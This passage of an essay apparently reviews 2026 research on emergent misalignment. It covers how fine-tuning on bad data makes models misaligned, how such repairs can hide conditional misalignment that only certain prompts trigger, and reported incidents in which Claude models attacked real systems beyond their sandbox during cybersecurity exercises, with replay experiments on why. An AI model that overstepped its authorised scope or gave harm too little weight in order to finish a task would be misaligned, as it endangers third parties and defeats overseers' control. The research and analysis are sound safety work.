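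Training a model on bad data does not seem to destroy the good concepts it already had. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then added an honesty direction from the original model to the retrained one. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%. Misaligned answers fell only to between 20% and 25%, so lost honesty accounted for only part of the misalignment.

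Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training examples. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a model previously trained only to be helpful became safer after training on examples that followed a written constitution, even on categories of question that the examples left out. However, the ranking of the ethical perspectives tested could change as the questions became less familiar.

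On whether training can attach behaviour to an existing concept, then, Carlsmith seems to be right. Developers can even do it by accident.

### Whether the repair lasts

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than one retrained on secure code. The health advice apparently stopped the insecure-code training from affecting other answers without fully undoing it.

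Some of this ease may come from how the training data was built. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples restored the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and they conclude that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappears. They used one base model and mostly one dataset, so this doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but it does show that such experiments should control for answer length. Discreet replies are often shorter than replies that leak information, so a developer repairing the assistant in Alex's case should match lengths too.

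A repaired model may also misbehave only when a prompt resembles the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

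They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model passed the standard tests, but when told to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. That is about ten answers in 2,400, which is weak evidence that the chat training failed to repair the model. The evidence is much stronger for models trained on a mix of good and bad data. When 20% of the data was insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with the Python prompt and fewer than 0.4% without it, so standard tests would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

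Researchers can partly predict where such problems will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activity before narrow training helps predict how badly it will later answer particular questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the effect weakens as prompts get further from the training data in the model's representation space. If repairs spread in the same way, they will be weakest on prompts unlike the repair data. After a repair, investigators could use this distance to decide where to look for remaining problems, as well as testing prompts that resemble the original bad data.

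### A false belief, or too little weight on harm

A series of incidents in 2026 raised the question, outside the laboratory, of whether a model that knows human values also cares about them. Four Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. Its fuller assessment in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew that explanation and attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

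If a false belief were the whole explanation, the models might have given harm its proper weight, and correcting the belief should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcripts from chosen points with edited evidence:

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before |
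| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a real business | Acted against the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | Acted against it 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Never acted against it |

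In the first row, the signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. A model can write that something might be real and still think it unlikely, so this result may not mean that the model knew about the harm and didn't care. If a model stops when the probability of real harm times its severity exceeds the value of finishing the task, evidence that raises the probability from 2% to 20% could change what it writes without changing what it does. But a model that needs near-certainty before it stops gives harm very little weight. If it stops only when the probability is above 90%, it treats attacking a stranger's system as only about 1.1 times as bad as failing an exercise.

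The belief also depended on the task. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, and they judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Momentum also affected its behavior. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

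Opus 4.7, by contrast, said when asked that the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said that it had authorisation 75% of the time. A false belief about permission explains much of its behaviour, though it questioned that permission in only 1.5% of replays. For Mythos 5, the better explanation seems to be that it gave too little weight to harm, and that this partly caused its false belief. Both models could represent the relevant limits, because plain statements changed what they did. The replays have weaknesses, however, because they began in the middle of transcripts that sometimes already contained harmful actions, and other language models graded most of the results.

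Anthropic found no single cause in training, but extra training on certain tasks reduced biased reasoning. These included impossible tasks in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the average score fell from 5.2 midway through training to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The improvement supports Carlsmith's view that ordinary training can strengthen a value. But Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, which supports the pessimists' doubts about judging an AI by its behaviour in familiar situations.

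### What would change minds

Optimists should worry if a model that clearly represents a value keeps ignoring it after varied, well-controlled training, or if repairs hold less well as models become more capable. Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident doesn't show such a decline. The more capable Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly concluding that it was in a simulation, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would act when the stakes are real.

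It is harder to say what evidence would change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. They expect good behaviour now to reveal little about an AI that can reshape the world, and nobody can safely test such an AI. Models that kept to their values under every attempt to talk them out of it, without separate filters on their inputs and outputs, would be some evidence against their view. It would be better evidence if researchers could examine a model's internal activity and correctly predict where a trained value will fail in situations very unlike its training. If those predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable, good behaviour in familiar situations would no longer be the main reason to trust a model in unfamiliar ones.
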